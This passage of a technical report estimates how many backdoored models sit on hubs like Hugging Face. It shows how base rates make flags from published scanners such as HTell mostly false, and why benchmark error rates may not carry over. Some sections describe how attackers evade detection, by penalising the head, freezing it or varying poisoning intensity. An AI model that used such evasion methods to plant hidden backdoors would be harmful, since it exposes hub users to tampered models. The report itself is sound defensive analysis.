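| Downloads, if all 100 models are typical of the least popular 98.5 per cent | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| Downloads, if one of the 100 is typical of the top 0.01 per cent | About 1 in 200 |

The last two rows describe the same number of backdoored repositories but differ by a factor of about 6,000. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of risk, because one automated system can download the same model many times.

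The number of backdoored repositories could also jump if a backdoor spread through a large model family. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. If a backdoor spread to a tenth of a family that size, about 15,000 models would carry it, or roughly 1 in 200 of all models on the hub. Qwen is only an example of size here, with no suggestion that it is backdoored.

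Copies also affect scan results, because a scanner will tend to give them similar scores. If the illustrative hub's 100 backdoored models all come from one attack, a scanner with a TPR of 90 per cent might catch nearly all of them or almost none.

Repositories are still the natural unit for the illustrative hub, because the operators would have to decide what to do about each flagged repository. They could save effort by grouping the copies first.

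### Estimating prevalence from the number of flags

A hub could try to work out the prevalence by running a scanner on everything and correcting for its errors. The flags come from both backdoored and clean models, so

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent, the scanner flags 10,089 of the illustrative hub's 1,000,000 models, a flag rate of 1.0089 per cent. The formula gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which matches the hub's true rate of 1 backdoored model in 10,000.

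Of those 10,089 flags, 9,999 are false. The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the FPR causes a large error in the result. The table shows what the operators would conclude from the same 10,089 flags if they assumed the wrong FPR.

| FPR the operators assume | Estimated prevalence | Estimated backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.12% | 11,210 |
| 0.9% | 0.12% | 1,222 |
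| 0.99% | 0.02% | 212 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1.1% | −0.10% | −1,025 |
| 2% | −1.13% | −11,263 |

An error of one percentage point in the FPR changes the estimated prevalence by slightly more than one percentage point, which is over 100 times the true prevalence. An error of a tenth of a point changes the estimate from 100 backdoored models to about 1,200 or to a negative number. To estimate the prevalence to within half its true value, the operators would need to know the FPR to within about 0.0045 percentage points, or one clean model in 22,000. Tests on a few dozen clean models can't measure the FPR that precisely.

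An error in the TPR changes the estimate much less. If the operators assumed a TPR of 45 per cent, half the true value, the estimate would only double, to about 2 in 10,000.

The formula works well on a benchmark where half the models are backdoored. The same scanner flags 45.5 per cent of all models there, and assuming an FPR of 2 per cent instead of 1 lowers the estimated share of backdoored models only from 50 per cent to 49.4. The formula fails on a hub because backdoored models account for so few of the flags.

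The scan in *CLIBE* shows the same problem with real data. It flagged 3 of 49 models, or 6.1 per cent. With an assumed TPR of 90 per cent, the estimated prevalence is 6.8 per cent if the FPR is zero and −1.7 per cent if the FPR is 7.5 per cent. Both FPRs appear in the paper's tests.

### Three scenarios

Since the prevalence is unknown, it makes sense to check whether the conclusions hold across several values. The table gives three, with the number of backdoored models each would imply on the illustrative hub and on a hub the size of Hugging Face in late October 2026.

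| Prevalence | Backdoored models on the illustrative hub | Backdoored models among 3,192,960 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 3,193 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 319 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 32 |

These are assumptions, and the true rate could fall outside this range. It could be below 1 in 100,000, as the malware count would suggest if it did carry over to backdoors, or above 1 in 1,000 if a backdoor spread through a large family of models.

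Investigating the suspected toxicity classifier could quickly change the evidence. If the 49 scanned models were a random sample, the chance that at least one was backdoored would be about 5 per cent at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and 0.05 per cent at 1 in 100,000. Confirming that one backdoor would therefore favour the highest of the three prevalence figures over the lowest by about 100 to 1. The more attackers prefer the kind of popular text model that the researchers chose to scan, the smaller that ratio would be.

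## What published detection rates would yield on a hub

A scanner's TPR and FPR, combined with an assumed prevalence, determine what fraction of its flags on a hub would be genuine. With one of the best published pairs of rates and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about one flag in 214 would be genuine. That scanner caught almost every backdoor in its tests, so the fraction is low almost entirely because of false positives, and catching the few backdoors it missed would hardly raise it.

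### HTell and its published rates

The calculation needs a TPR and an FPR at the same threshold, and many published results don't include both. ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors described by Reese and colleagues, had an average accuracy of 94 per cent on 304 clean and 290 backdoored models, which is about 36 mistakes. Its FPR could be anywhere from zero, if all the mistakes were missed backdoors, to about 12 per cent, if all were false alarms. At the upper end, it would flag nearly 120,000 clean models on the illustrative hub.

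*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) reports both rates for HTell, a detector for image classifiers. An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a head, usually the last layer or two, which turns that vector into a probability for each class. A backdoored head has to choose the attacker's target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the image. Training for this tends to enlarge or distort the region of latent vectors that the head assigns to the target class. Without using any images, HTell feeds random vectors straight into the head, averages each class's probability over all of them, and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In one test on ten-class digit classifiers, the threshold was 0.179, compared with the average of 0.1 that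 each class would get from an even spread.

HTell takes about 13 milliseconds per model, so checking a million models would take about three and a half hours of computing, plus loading time. Computing time would not stop a hub from running it on every image classifier it holds.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 6,000 backdoored and more than 700 clean models. On the main held-out part, HTell caught 4,803 of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 9 of 426 clean ones, so they report a TPR of 99.03 per cent and an FPR of 2.11 per cent.

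The calculations below assume that HTell's rates hold on a mixed hub. This is generous, because most hubs also contain language models and many other kinds of model that HTell wasn't built for. False positive rates can change even among similar models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

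### From counts to Bayes' theorem

HTell would flag about 99 of the illustrative hub's 100 backdoored models (100 × 0.9903). It would also flag about 21,098 of the clean models (999,900 × 0.0211). Precision is therefore 99 / (99 + 21,098), or 0.47 per cent.

The same steps work for any hub. If it holds *N* models and the prevalence is π, then π*N* models are backdoored and the scanner flags π*N* × TPR of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are clean, and the scanner flags (1 − π)*N* × FPR of those. Dividing the genuine flags by all flags removes *N*:

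precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem. People who treat the TPR and the precision as the same number commit the base-rate fallacy.

The table applies the formula to 1,000,000 models at the three assumed prevalences, and to an even split for comparison.

| Prevalence | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,150 | 10,550 | 97.9% |
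| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 21,079 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 21,098 | 0.47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 21,100 | 0.05% |

Precision was even higher on HTell's own test set, where backdoored models outnumber clean ones by more than eleven to one. Of HTell's 4,812 flags, 4,803 (99.8 per cent) were correct.

Nearly every model in the last three rows is clean, so the number of false flags is almost the same in each. The hub's operators could therefore predict their workload fairly well without knowing the prevalence. The scan would flag between 21,000 and 22,100 models in each case, but as few as 10 or as many as 990 of them could be backdoored.

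Scanning only new uploads would yield the same proportions, spread over time. At Hugging Face's recent rate of about 2,000 uploads a day, HTell would produce about 42 false flags a day.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The share of flags that are false, 1 − precision, has the same denominator as precision, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

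precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The odds that a flagged model has a backdoor equal the odds before the scan multiplied by TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio of a flag. HTell's likelihood ratio is 0.9903 / 0.0211, or about 47.

A flag from HTell therefore multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 47, whatever the prevalence. On an evenly split benchmark, the odds rise from even to 47 to 1. On the illustrative hub, they start at 1 to 9,999 and reach only about 1 to 213, which means the chance of a backdoor rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.47 per cent. That could justify looking at the model more closely, but it would be a poor reason to accuse its uploader.

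A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 2.1 per cent of the models scanned are backdoored (prior odds of 1 to 47). The illustrative hub would need almost 21,000 backdoored models to reach that prevalence.

Yu and colleagues also tested HTell on "poisoned model zoos", collections meant to resemble the mix of clean and backdoored models people might gather online. HTell ranked the models very well, but even the cleanest collection had 10 backdoored models for every 100 clean ones. At that prevalence, a likelihood ratio of 47 would make about 82 per cent of flags correct. The proportion of backdoored models on the illustrative hub is about 900 times lower.

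The likelihood ratio can also be used to compare detectors. Yu and colleagues ran HTell and seven older detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. The last column shows how many clean models each detector would flag for every backdoored one on the illustrative hub.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio | False flags per genuine flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98.96% | 1.72% | 58 | About 170 |
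| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.64% | 3.8 | About 2,600 |
| DQ | 57.78% | 15.51% | 3.7 | About 2,700 |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.19% | 15.09% | 3.1 | About 3,200 |
| FreeEagle | 35.04% | 12.5% | 2.8 | About 3,600 |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 1.8 | About 5,500 |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% | 1.5 | About 6,700 |
| DF-TND | 7.33% | 9.05% | 0.8 | About 12,300 |

BARBIE has the second-highest TPR in the table but nearly the lowest likelihood ratio, because it also flags more than half of the clean models. On the illustrative hub, it would catch 88 backdoored models and flag about 590,000 clean ones.

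The comparison probably favors HTell. Its developers ran the tests on their own benchmark, although they used the official versions of the other detectors and retuned their thresholds. They also appear to count a backdoored model as caught only if the detector identifies the attacker's target class, except for BARBIE, which doesn't try to. Some of the older detectors may therefore be better at simply flagging a backdoored model than their ratios suggest. HTell's own ratio, 58 here and 47 on the larger set, is also uncertain because the FPRs rest on only four and nine false positives.

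### The same argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, in which software monitors a computer system for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that, contrary to what people had previously thought, the false alarm rate is what limits such software. The fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), credits the idea behind the approach to earlier work by Matthews.

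Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. He then imagines a small office whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, 2 in every 100,000 records would be affected.

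A detector that caught every intrusion there would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

He concludes that one should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of harmless events. By that measure, HTell's FPR of 2.11 per cent, which sounds low, amounts to 213 false flags for every genuine one.

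Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, while a few that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. HTell is more like the detectors of unusual behaviour, since it looks for an unusual response in the head rather than a specific trigger. Very low FPRs may therefore be hard to reach with backdoor scanners, although results from system logs in the 1990s are only weak evidence about neural networks.

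### The false positive rate a hub would need

Half of all flags are correct when the genuine and false ones are equal in number, so that π·TPR = (1 − π)·FPR. Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π)

If 1 in 10,000 models is backdoored, a scanner with HTell's true positive rate needs a false positive rate of at most 0.9903 / 9,999, or about 0.0099 per cent, for at least half of the models it flags to be backdoored. On a hub of one million models, that allows about 99 false positives among the 999,900 clean models. HTell's published false positive rate is 213 times this limit.

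An operator might accept a lower precision or require a higher one. For a target precision *q*, the required FPR is the same expression multiplied by (1 − *q*)/*q*. The table holds HTell's TPR fixed and varies the base rate and *q*.

| Prevalence | FPR for 10% precision | FPR for 50% precision | FPR for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.89% | 0.099% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.089% | 0.0099% | 0.0011% |
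| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0089% | 0.00099% | 0.00011% |

HTell's FPR exceeds every value in this table, even the largest, at which nine flags in ten would still be false. Its developers set the threshold for each architecture to catch as many backdoored models as possible while keeping the FPR below 5 per cent, about 500 times the rate that would make half the flags correct on the illustrative hub. A higher threshold would reduce the false flags but probably miss more backdoors. The 426 clean models are too few to show how many more, because a single false positive among them is already an FPR of 0.23 per cent.

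Improving HTell's TPR would barely raise its precision. If it caught all 100 backdoored models on the illustrative hub, it would find one more than before, and precision would rise from 0.467 to 0.472 per cent. The TPR is already so high that perfecting it would increase the likelihood ratio by only 1 per cent. The FPR has much more room to improve, and halving it would almost double precision, to 0.93 per cent. A version with half the TPR and a tenth of the FPR would have a precision of 2.3 per cent, though it would miss about 50 of the 100 backdoored models.

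*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, a real example of this trade-off. Several of its developers also worked on HTell. DFBScanner looks for anomalies in the weights and biases of a classifier's final layer without running the model, and the researchers mention Hugging Face as a platform where a defender could use it. Its TPR of 97.17 per cent is lower than HTell's, but its FPR is only 0.95 per cent, so its likelihood ratio is about 102.

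| On the illustrative hub | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 99 | 97 |
| Clean models flagged | 21,098 | 9,499 |
| Precision | 0.47% | 1.0% |

DFBScanner would miss two more backdoors than HTell and raise about 11,600 fewer false alarms. Most hubs would probably prefer it, though someone who chose a detector by its TPR would pick HTell. Both are for image classifiers, and their benchmarks aren't identical, so the comparison is approximate.

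Microsoft's scanner for language models appears to do far better. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a practical method that can scale to modern language-model hubs. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, a TPR of 87.8 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. An FPR of zero would give a precision of 100 per cent at any prevalence. However, a scanner with HTell's FPR of 2.11 per cent would also flag none of the 13 clean models about 76 per cent of the time, and its precision on the illustrative hub would be only 0.41 per cent. The results therefore don't establish whether the scanner's flags would be useful on a hub.

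### What an unflagged result means

The chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor follows from the same theorem, with the miss rate, 1 − TPR, in place of the TPR, and the true negative rate, 1 − FPR, in place of the FPR:

chance of a backdoor if unflagged = π(1 − TPR) / (π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR))

On the illustrative hub, HTell would leave about 978,800 models unflagged, and on average about one of them would have a backdoor. For an unflagged model, the scan would therefore lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million.

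An unflagged model is likely to be clean mainly because backdoors are rare. Even if a scanner flagged models at random, 99.99 per cent of the unflagged ones would be clean. Axelsson found the same in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector. The scan's own contribution is the change in the odds that a model is backdoored. When HTell doesn't flag a model, those odds fall by a factor of about 100, because HTell leaves 97.89 per cent of clean models unflagged but only 0.97 per cent of backdoored ones.

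The TPR matters much more here than for precision. If it fell from 99 to 98 per cent, precision would hardly change, but the number of backdoored models among the unflagged ones would double. The risk of downloading an unflagged model therefore depends on the TPR for whichever attack the uploader might have used, and an average over a benchmark can hide large differences between attacks.

Yu and colleagues tested two ways for an attacker who knows about HTell to avoid it. In the first, the attacker adds a penalty during training that keeps the head's weights and biases for the target class close to those for the other classes. HTell detected 53.6 per cent of these models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 38.6 per cent on a set of traffic signs. In the second, the attacker trains a clean model, freezes its head, and trains the backdoor into the backbone alone. HTell detected 10.7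 per cent of these models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 per cent on the traffic signs. Freezing the head lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

The table shows what an unflagged result would mean at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 if every backdoor on the hub were of one type.

| Type of backdoor | TPR | Chance of a backdoor in an unflagged model |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's mix of attacks | 99.03% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
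| Penalty on the head (CIFAR-10) | 53.6% | About 1 in 21,000 |
| Frozen head (traffic signs) | 5.0% | About 1 in 10,300 |

When a model's head is frozen, a user would learn almost nothing from HTell not flagging it. Feeding the random vectors in one block earlier recovered much of the loss, raising the TPR on frozen heads to about 90 per cent. No FPR has been published for this version, so its effect on precision is unknown.

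HTell's usual rule also doesn't suit backdoors that send different classes to different targets, or those whose poisoned training examples keep their correct labels, because there may be no single class that stands out. HTell has a variant for these cases. In the test with correctly labelled poisoned examples, the variant caught 97.7 per cent of backdoored models but flagged 3 of 30 clean ones. A hub that ran both versions to cover more attacks would get false flags from both.

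A few capable attackers could account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose 50 of the illustrative hub's backdoored models came from attackers who had never heard of HTell, and the other 50 had frozen heads and were caught 5 per cent of the time. HTell would miss about 48 models, nearly all of them with frozen heads, and about 1 in 20,000 unflagged models would have a backdoor.

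## Why benchmark error rates may not hold on a hub

The calculations for HTell assumed that its error rates on a hub would match those on its developers' benchmark. That is doubtful for both false positives and missed backdoors. People train the clean models on a hub in more varied ways than benchmark builders do, which can cause false positives. Attackers can also plant backdoors unlike the ones in benchmarks, and some detectors with a perfect AUC did much worse on these. The tests show that error rates can change a great deal, but most involve too few models to provide better estimates for a hub.

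### An average over a mix of models

A false positive rate is an average over whichever clean models the testers chose. If a hub's clean models fall into groups, with a share *w*₁ in the first group, *w*₂ in the second and so on, then

FPR on the hub = *w*₁·FPR₁ + *w*₂·FPR₂ + …

Suppose a scanner flags 0.1 per cent of clean models trained in the usual way and 30 per cent of clean models trained in a less common way. A benchmark of only the usual kind will give an FPR of 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of the illustrative hub's clean models are of the less common kind, the FPR there is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 30, or about 1.6 per cent. The scanner would flag about 16,000 clean models instead of 1,000, and 94 per cent of those false flags would be on models of the less common kind.

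The benchmark's false positive rate would be correct for its own models. It would mislead the hub's operators only because their mix of models is different, and they may not know which differences affect the scanner's results. The true positive rate also depends on the mix, because it is an average over types of backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some clean models have natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses that arise in ordinary training. Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), searched for them in 54 pre-trained models from sources they trusted, such as PyTorch's official website. An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), gives the split as 40 vision and 14 language models.

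The researchers sorted 20 known backdoor attacks into classes by how they change the input. For each class, they used an optimiser to search the clean models for a change of that kind that would make a model assign many inputs to one target category. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

Some of these worked very well. A patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made a clean copy of VGG16, an image classifier, put about 94 per cent of 50,000 test images in the same wrong class. The planted trigger shown for comparison covers 4.6 per cent. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a clean classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative get 90 per cent of the test reviews wrong.

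This could cause false positives. Many detectors use trigger inversion, which means searching for a small change to the input that makes the model give one answer to many different inputs. On the clean VGG16, such a search could find the natural patch. A detector that treated smaller triggers as more suspicious would rate this model as more suspicious than the one with the planted backdoor.

But natural backdoors don't always lead to a flag, since all 54 models had at least one and most detectors don't flag every clean model. Tao and colleagues also found that existing defences, which mainly target planted backdoors, work less well on natural ones. So their count of natural backdoors can't be used as a false positive rate. The count also comes from older model designs such as VGG16 and DenseNet-161, and large language models may be different.

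Natural backdoors have been traced mainly to the composition of the training data, with some influence from architecture and training procedure. If that is right, they should be more common in models trained on some datasets than on others, and a benchmark built from a few datasets could easily have too many or too few of them to represent a hub.

### TrojAI's studies of clean models

False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, and its evaluators ran several studies to find out whether natural backdoors caused them. They first took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. Over the first twelve rounds, these made up 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or about 7 per cent. The share ranged from 14 per cent in Rounds 1 and 5 to 1 per cent in Round 11.

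The evaluators then compared the training settings of these models with those of randomly chosen groups of clean models from the same round. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. This technique trains a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In Round 5, half of the 36 misclassified models were trained on one of the round's 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. The evaluators could not tell whether those reviews create natural weaknesses or whether the detectors performed poorly on models trained on them.

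These patterns did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were not wrongly flagged. The patterns could also lead a benchmark to overstate false positives on a hub. TrojAI's organisers deliberately gave many clean models adversarial training. If few uploaders use it, a hub would have fewer false positives from this cause than TrojAI did.

Another study tested the explanation more directly, using the traffic-sign classifiers of Round 11. For both clean and backdoored models, the evaluators optimised patches to make the model misread a sign. Some patches on backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on both kinds of model, but less reliably than planted triggers, which almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to be distorting the programme's results.

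Round 11 was a poor choice for studying what causes false positives, because only 1 of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored by half of the teams. The same test would have been more informative on Round 1, another image round, where this happened to 7 of the 50 clean models.

The evaluators also looked for natural weaknesses that need no artificial patch. They trained a classifier on satellite photographs and found that its error rate on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They suggested that future research check whether models with stronger natural weaknesses produce more false positives.

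Work on language models was at an earlier stage. The researchers studied how versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 with planted backdoors attend to the trigger word, and hoped that others would extend the analysis to natural backdoors. Their study gives no indication of how many clean language models have natural backdoors. According to the programme's closing chapter, TrojAI overcame the problem of natural weaknesses, but the chapter also lists them, together with false positives, as a subject for further research. The studies better support the view that natural weaknesses need further research.

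### Whether flagging a natural backdoor is a mistake

A flag on the clean VGG16 would be correct under the definition that Tao and colleagues use. They say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and there is a trigger that sends most of the inputs it is meant for to a target class without changing how a person would classify them. It makes no difference whether anyone planted the trigger. They compare this with software, where a security hole is a vulnerability whether an attacker inserted it or a programmer introduced it by mistake.

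Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, take the opposite view. Their detector, AMDET, examines the part of a vision-language model that processes text. They noticed that a planted trigger makes the model's internal representations of all the words in a prompt unusually similar, so AMDET searches for an artificial input that has this effect. The search also found an input with a similar effect in OpenAI's official version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. They call this a natural backdoor, and they added a filter that removes such cases by examining how the quantity being optimised changes around the input the search found.

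TrojAI's evaluators also defined trojans by intent. They labeled each model "clean" or "poisoned" according to what they had done to it, and came to prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that someone intended harm.

The disagreement is mostly about what scanning is for. A company that uses a model to filter abusive comments has good reason to worry about any phrase that gets past the filter, whoever is responsible. A hub deciding whether to remove a model needs to know whether the uploader, or someone before them, tampered with it. The broader definition can't help with that decision, because if every model has at least one natural backdoor, as all 54 did, the prevalence is 100 per cent and a perfect scanner would flag the entire hub.

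It therefore makes sense for a hub to count natural backdoors as false positives when it evaluates a scanner, and to tell users about severe ones separately. In practice, natural and planted backdoors can be hard to tell apart. For example, nobody has established which kind the suspicious toxicity classifier on Hugging Face has. A filter like AMDET's could also encourage attackers to make planted backdoors look natural.

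### Clean models with different training

Some detectors react to ordinary differences in training, so they can flag a clean model even when it has no natural backdoor. TrojAI's evaluators found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of passes over the data. The teams had tuned their detectors extensively for each round.

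*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives a clear example. Its detector subtracts the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned one and looks for words on which the change acts unusually strongly. The threshold is the highest score among clean fine-tuned models not used to calibrate the detector. When all the clean models had the same training recipe, the detector produced no false positives. In a later test on six clean models, it produced two false positives at a quarter of the usual learning rate, both only about 5 per cent above the threshold.

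When each model's weight changes were rescaled to a typical size before being compared, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. This is encouraging because it shows that a false positive with a known cause can sometimes be removed without losing any detections. But the correction came only after someone tested a different learning rate. Uploaders also vary the dataset, the length of training, the number format and much else, and each of these could need its own test.

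Even with a single recipe, clean models can vary much more in one family than in another. In the same experiments, the weight changes in clean versions of the small model SmolLM2 ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times their typical size. For Qwen2.5, the range was 0.60 to 1.27. Someone who had seen only the SmolLM2 models could reasonably set limits that many clean Qwen2.5 models would fail.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that had more trouble with clean models. The scanner feeds a language model rare and special tokens, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the output for dangerous requests such as launching a program. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a test on 22 models, it labelled all 17 clean models and one of the five backdoored models "suspicious". It labelled the other four "backdoored".

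What this means for a hub depends on which labels count as a flag.

| What counts as a flag | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Backdoored" only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |
| "Backdoored" or "suspicious" | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 |

In the second row, the scanner flags everything, so a flag carries no information. The first row looks much better, but Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules using these models and warns that the counts do not estimate its accuracy on other models. Earlier versions raised false alarms over harmless text, including a tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data.

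The scanner labelled the clean models "suspicious" because rare and special tokens can behave differently from ordinary text even in an untampered model. In an earlier panel of eight models, it had given the same label to well-known models such as Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. A separate rule, which looks for large changes from the original weights, flagged a harmless fine-tuned model along with two backdoored ones. Fine-tuning changes weights whatever its purpose, and a hub has many fine-tuned models.

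### A test on 30,000 models

The largest of these studies, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security, 2026), tested detectors that, like HTell, need no sample inputs. Such detectors would be convenient for a hub, which often has no access to suitable data. Researchers had rarely tried them on pre-trained models, so the study used a benchmark of more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks.

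The existing detectors failed on most pre-trained models, which according to the study leads to "a false sense of security". That phrase suggests the detectors missed backdoors, since false alarms would make users more worried. Improving the detectors helped but left serious weaknesses. The study's new detector, based on how quickly a model converges, outperformed the existing methods, but the study still describes the problem as unsolved.

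Compared with the small tests, this is stronger evidence that a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to the kinds of model people download. But it can't replace HTell's rates in the calculations, because a failure could mean that a detector flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. A detector that flagged 90 per cent of all models would raise about 900,000 false flags on the illustrative hub, while one that flagged almost none would create very little work for the hub's operators but miss nearly every backdoor.

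### Backdoors that differ from the benchmark's

Benchmark builders choose how thoroughly to train each backdoor into a model, and this choice affects how easy the backdoor is to find. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensely they trained language models on poisoned data. They tested detectors that use trigger inversion and others that use meta-classifiers, which learn from examples of clean and backdoored models. For both kinds, backdoors were significantly harder to detect when the training was either gentler or more aggressive than usual.

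Surprisingly, more training did not leave a clearer trace. Meta-classifiers may learn what backdoors of the usual intensity look like, which would make models trained less or more intensively unfamiliar to them. Whatever the reason, an attacker doesn't have to follow the benchmark's settings, so a detector's TPR on a hub could be well below its TPR at one intensity.

Benchmarks also leave out unreliable backdoors. In TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models, a backdoored model qualified only if all its triggers had attack success rates above 95 per cent. This rule is sensible for a competition, because a model whose backdoor hardly works would be difficult to label. But an attacker may be satisfied with a less reliable backdoor, since one that works on 30 per cent of triggered inputs has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

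TrojAI researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested detectors on backdoored models whose attacks were too weak to qualify for the benchmark. They started with an August 2023 round of models that answer questions about a text. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the round's measure of attack success, where 0.75 was needed to qualify. The detectors found them almost as easily as the models that had qualified, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

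The result was very different in the April 2024 round. The researchers tried the four best detectors, which all had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, on 12 models whose triggers all had success rates below 95 per cent. The detectors' AUCs varied widely on these models, and the worst was close to random guessing. The backdoors in these models had only fallen short of a high success threshold, while those in the earlier round usually failed.

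Twelve models are too few to rank the four detectors or to estimate how common such failures are. The difference between the two rounds also means that weaker backdoors are not always harder to find. But a hub's operators choosing a detector from the official results would have seen four perfect scores and could not have known which would hold up under this change.

A detector's margin can also shrink when it is used on a different kind of model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that backdoored versions of SmolLM2, the model used for most of the development, scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, while some backdoored versions of Qwen2.5 scored only 1.34 times the threshold. The detector still caught them. The paper also cites another weights-only detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

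A hub's operators would notice a rise in a scanner's FPR more easily than a fall in its TPR. A higher FPR would increase the number of flags, which they could detect if they had a reliable figure to compare it with. They would have almost no way to notice a lower TPR, because nobody would know that the missed models were backdoored.

### False positives in families

False flags may cluster in ways that the average FPR doesn't show. Versions of the same base model tend to get similar scores, so a peculiarity that triggers a false flag on one may do so on hundreds of others.

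*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning acts on it. Without any correction, the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the method measured came from the base model rather than the fine-tuning. This shows why a detector's errors on related models are unlikely to be independent, although the correlation is between token rankings and not between false flags. Shared training data could have a similar effect, as the grocery reviews in TrojAI's fifth round suggest.

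Suppose that the illustrative hub's clean models belong to equal families of *m* models, and that the errors of any two models in a family have a correlation ρ. The expected number of false flags is the same as if all errors were independent, but the standard deviation is larger:

standard deviation = √(*N* × FPR × (1 − FPR) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ))

Here *N* is the number of clean models. The table shows the result for an FPR of 1 per cent and families of 1,000.

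| Correlation within a family | Expected false flags | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.1 | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 (the whole family or none of it) | About 10,000 | About 3,100 |

If errors were independent, the operators could expect between about 9,800 and 10,200 false flags. If the scanner flagged or cleared each model family as a whole, the count could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,000 to 16,000, even though the scanner's average error rate was what its developers had claimed.

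Real families vary greatly in size, which makes the total even less predictable. By one count, Qwen derivatives make up close to 5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. If a scanner wrongly flagged every model in a family like this because of a feature they share, its FPR on the hub would rise by nearly five percentage points. The error would not show up in a benchmark that didn't include the family.

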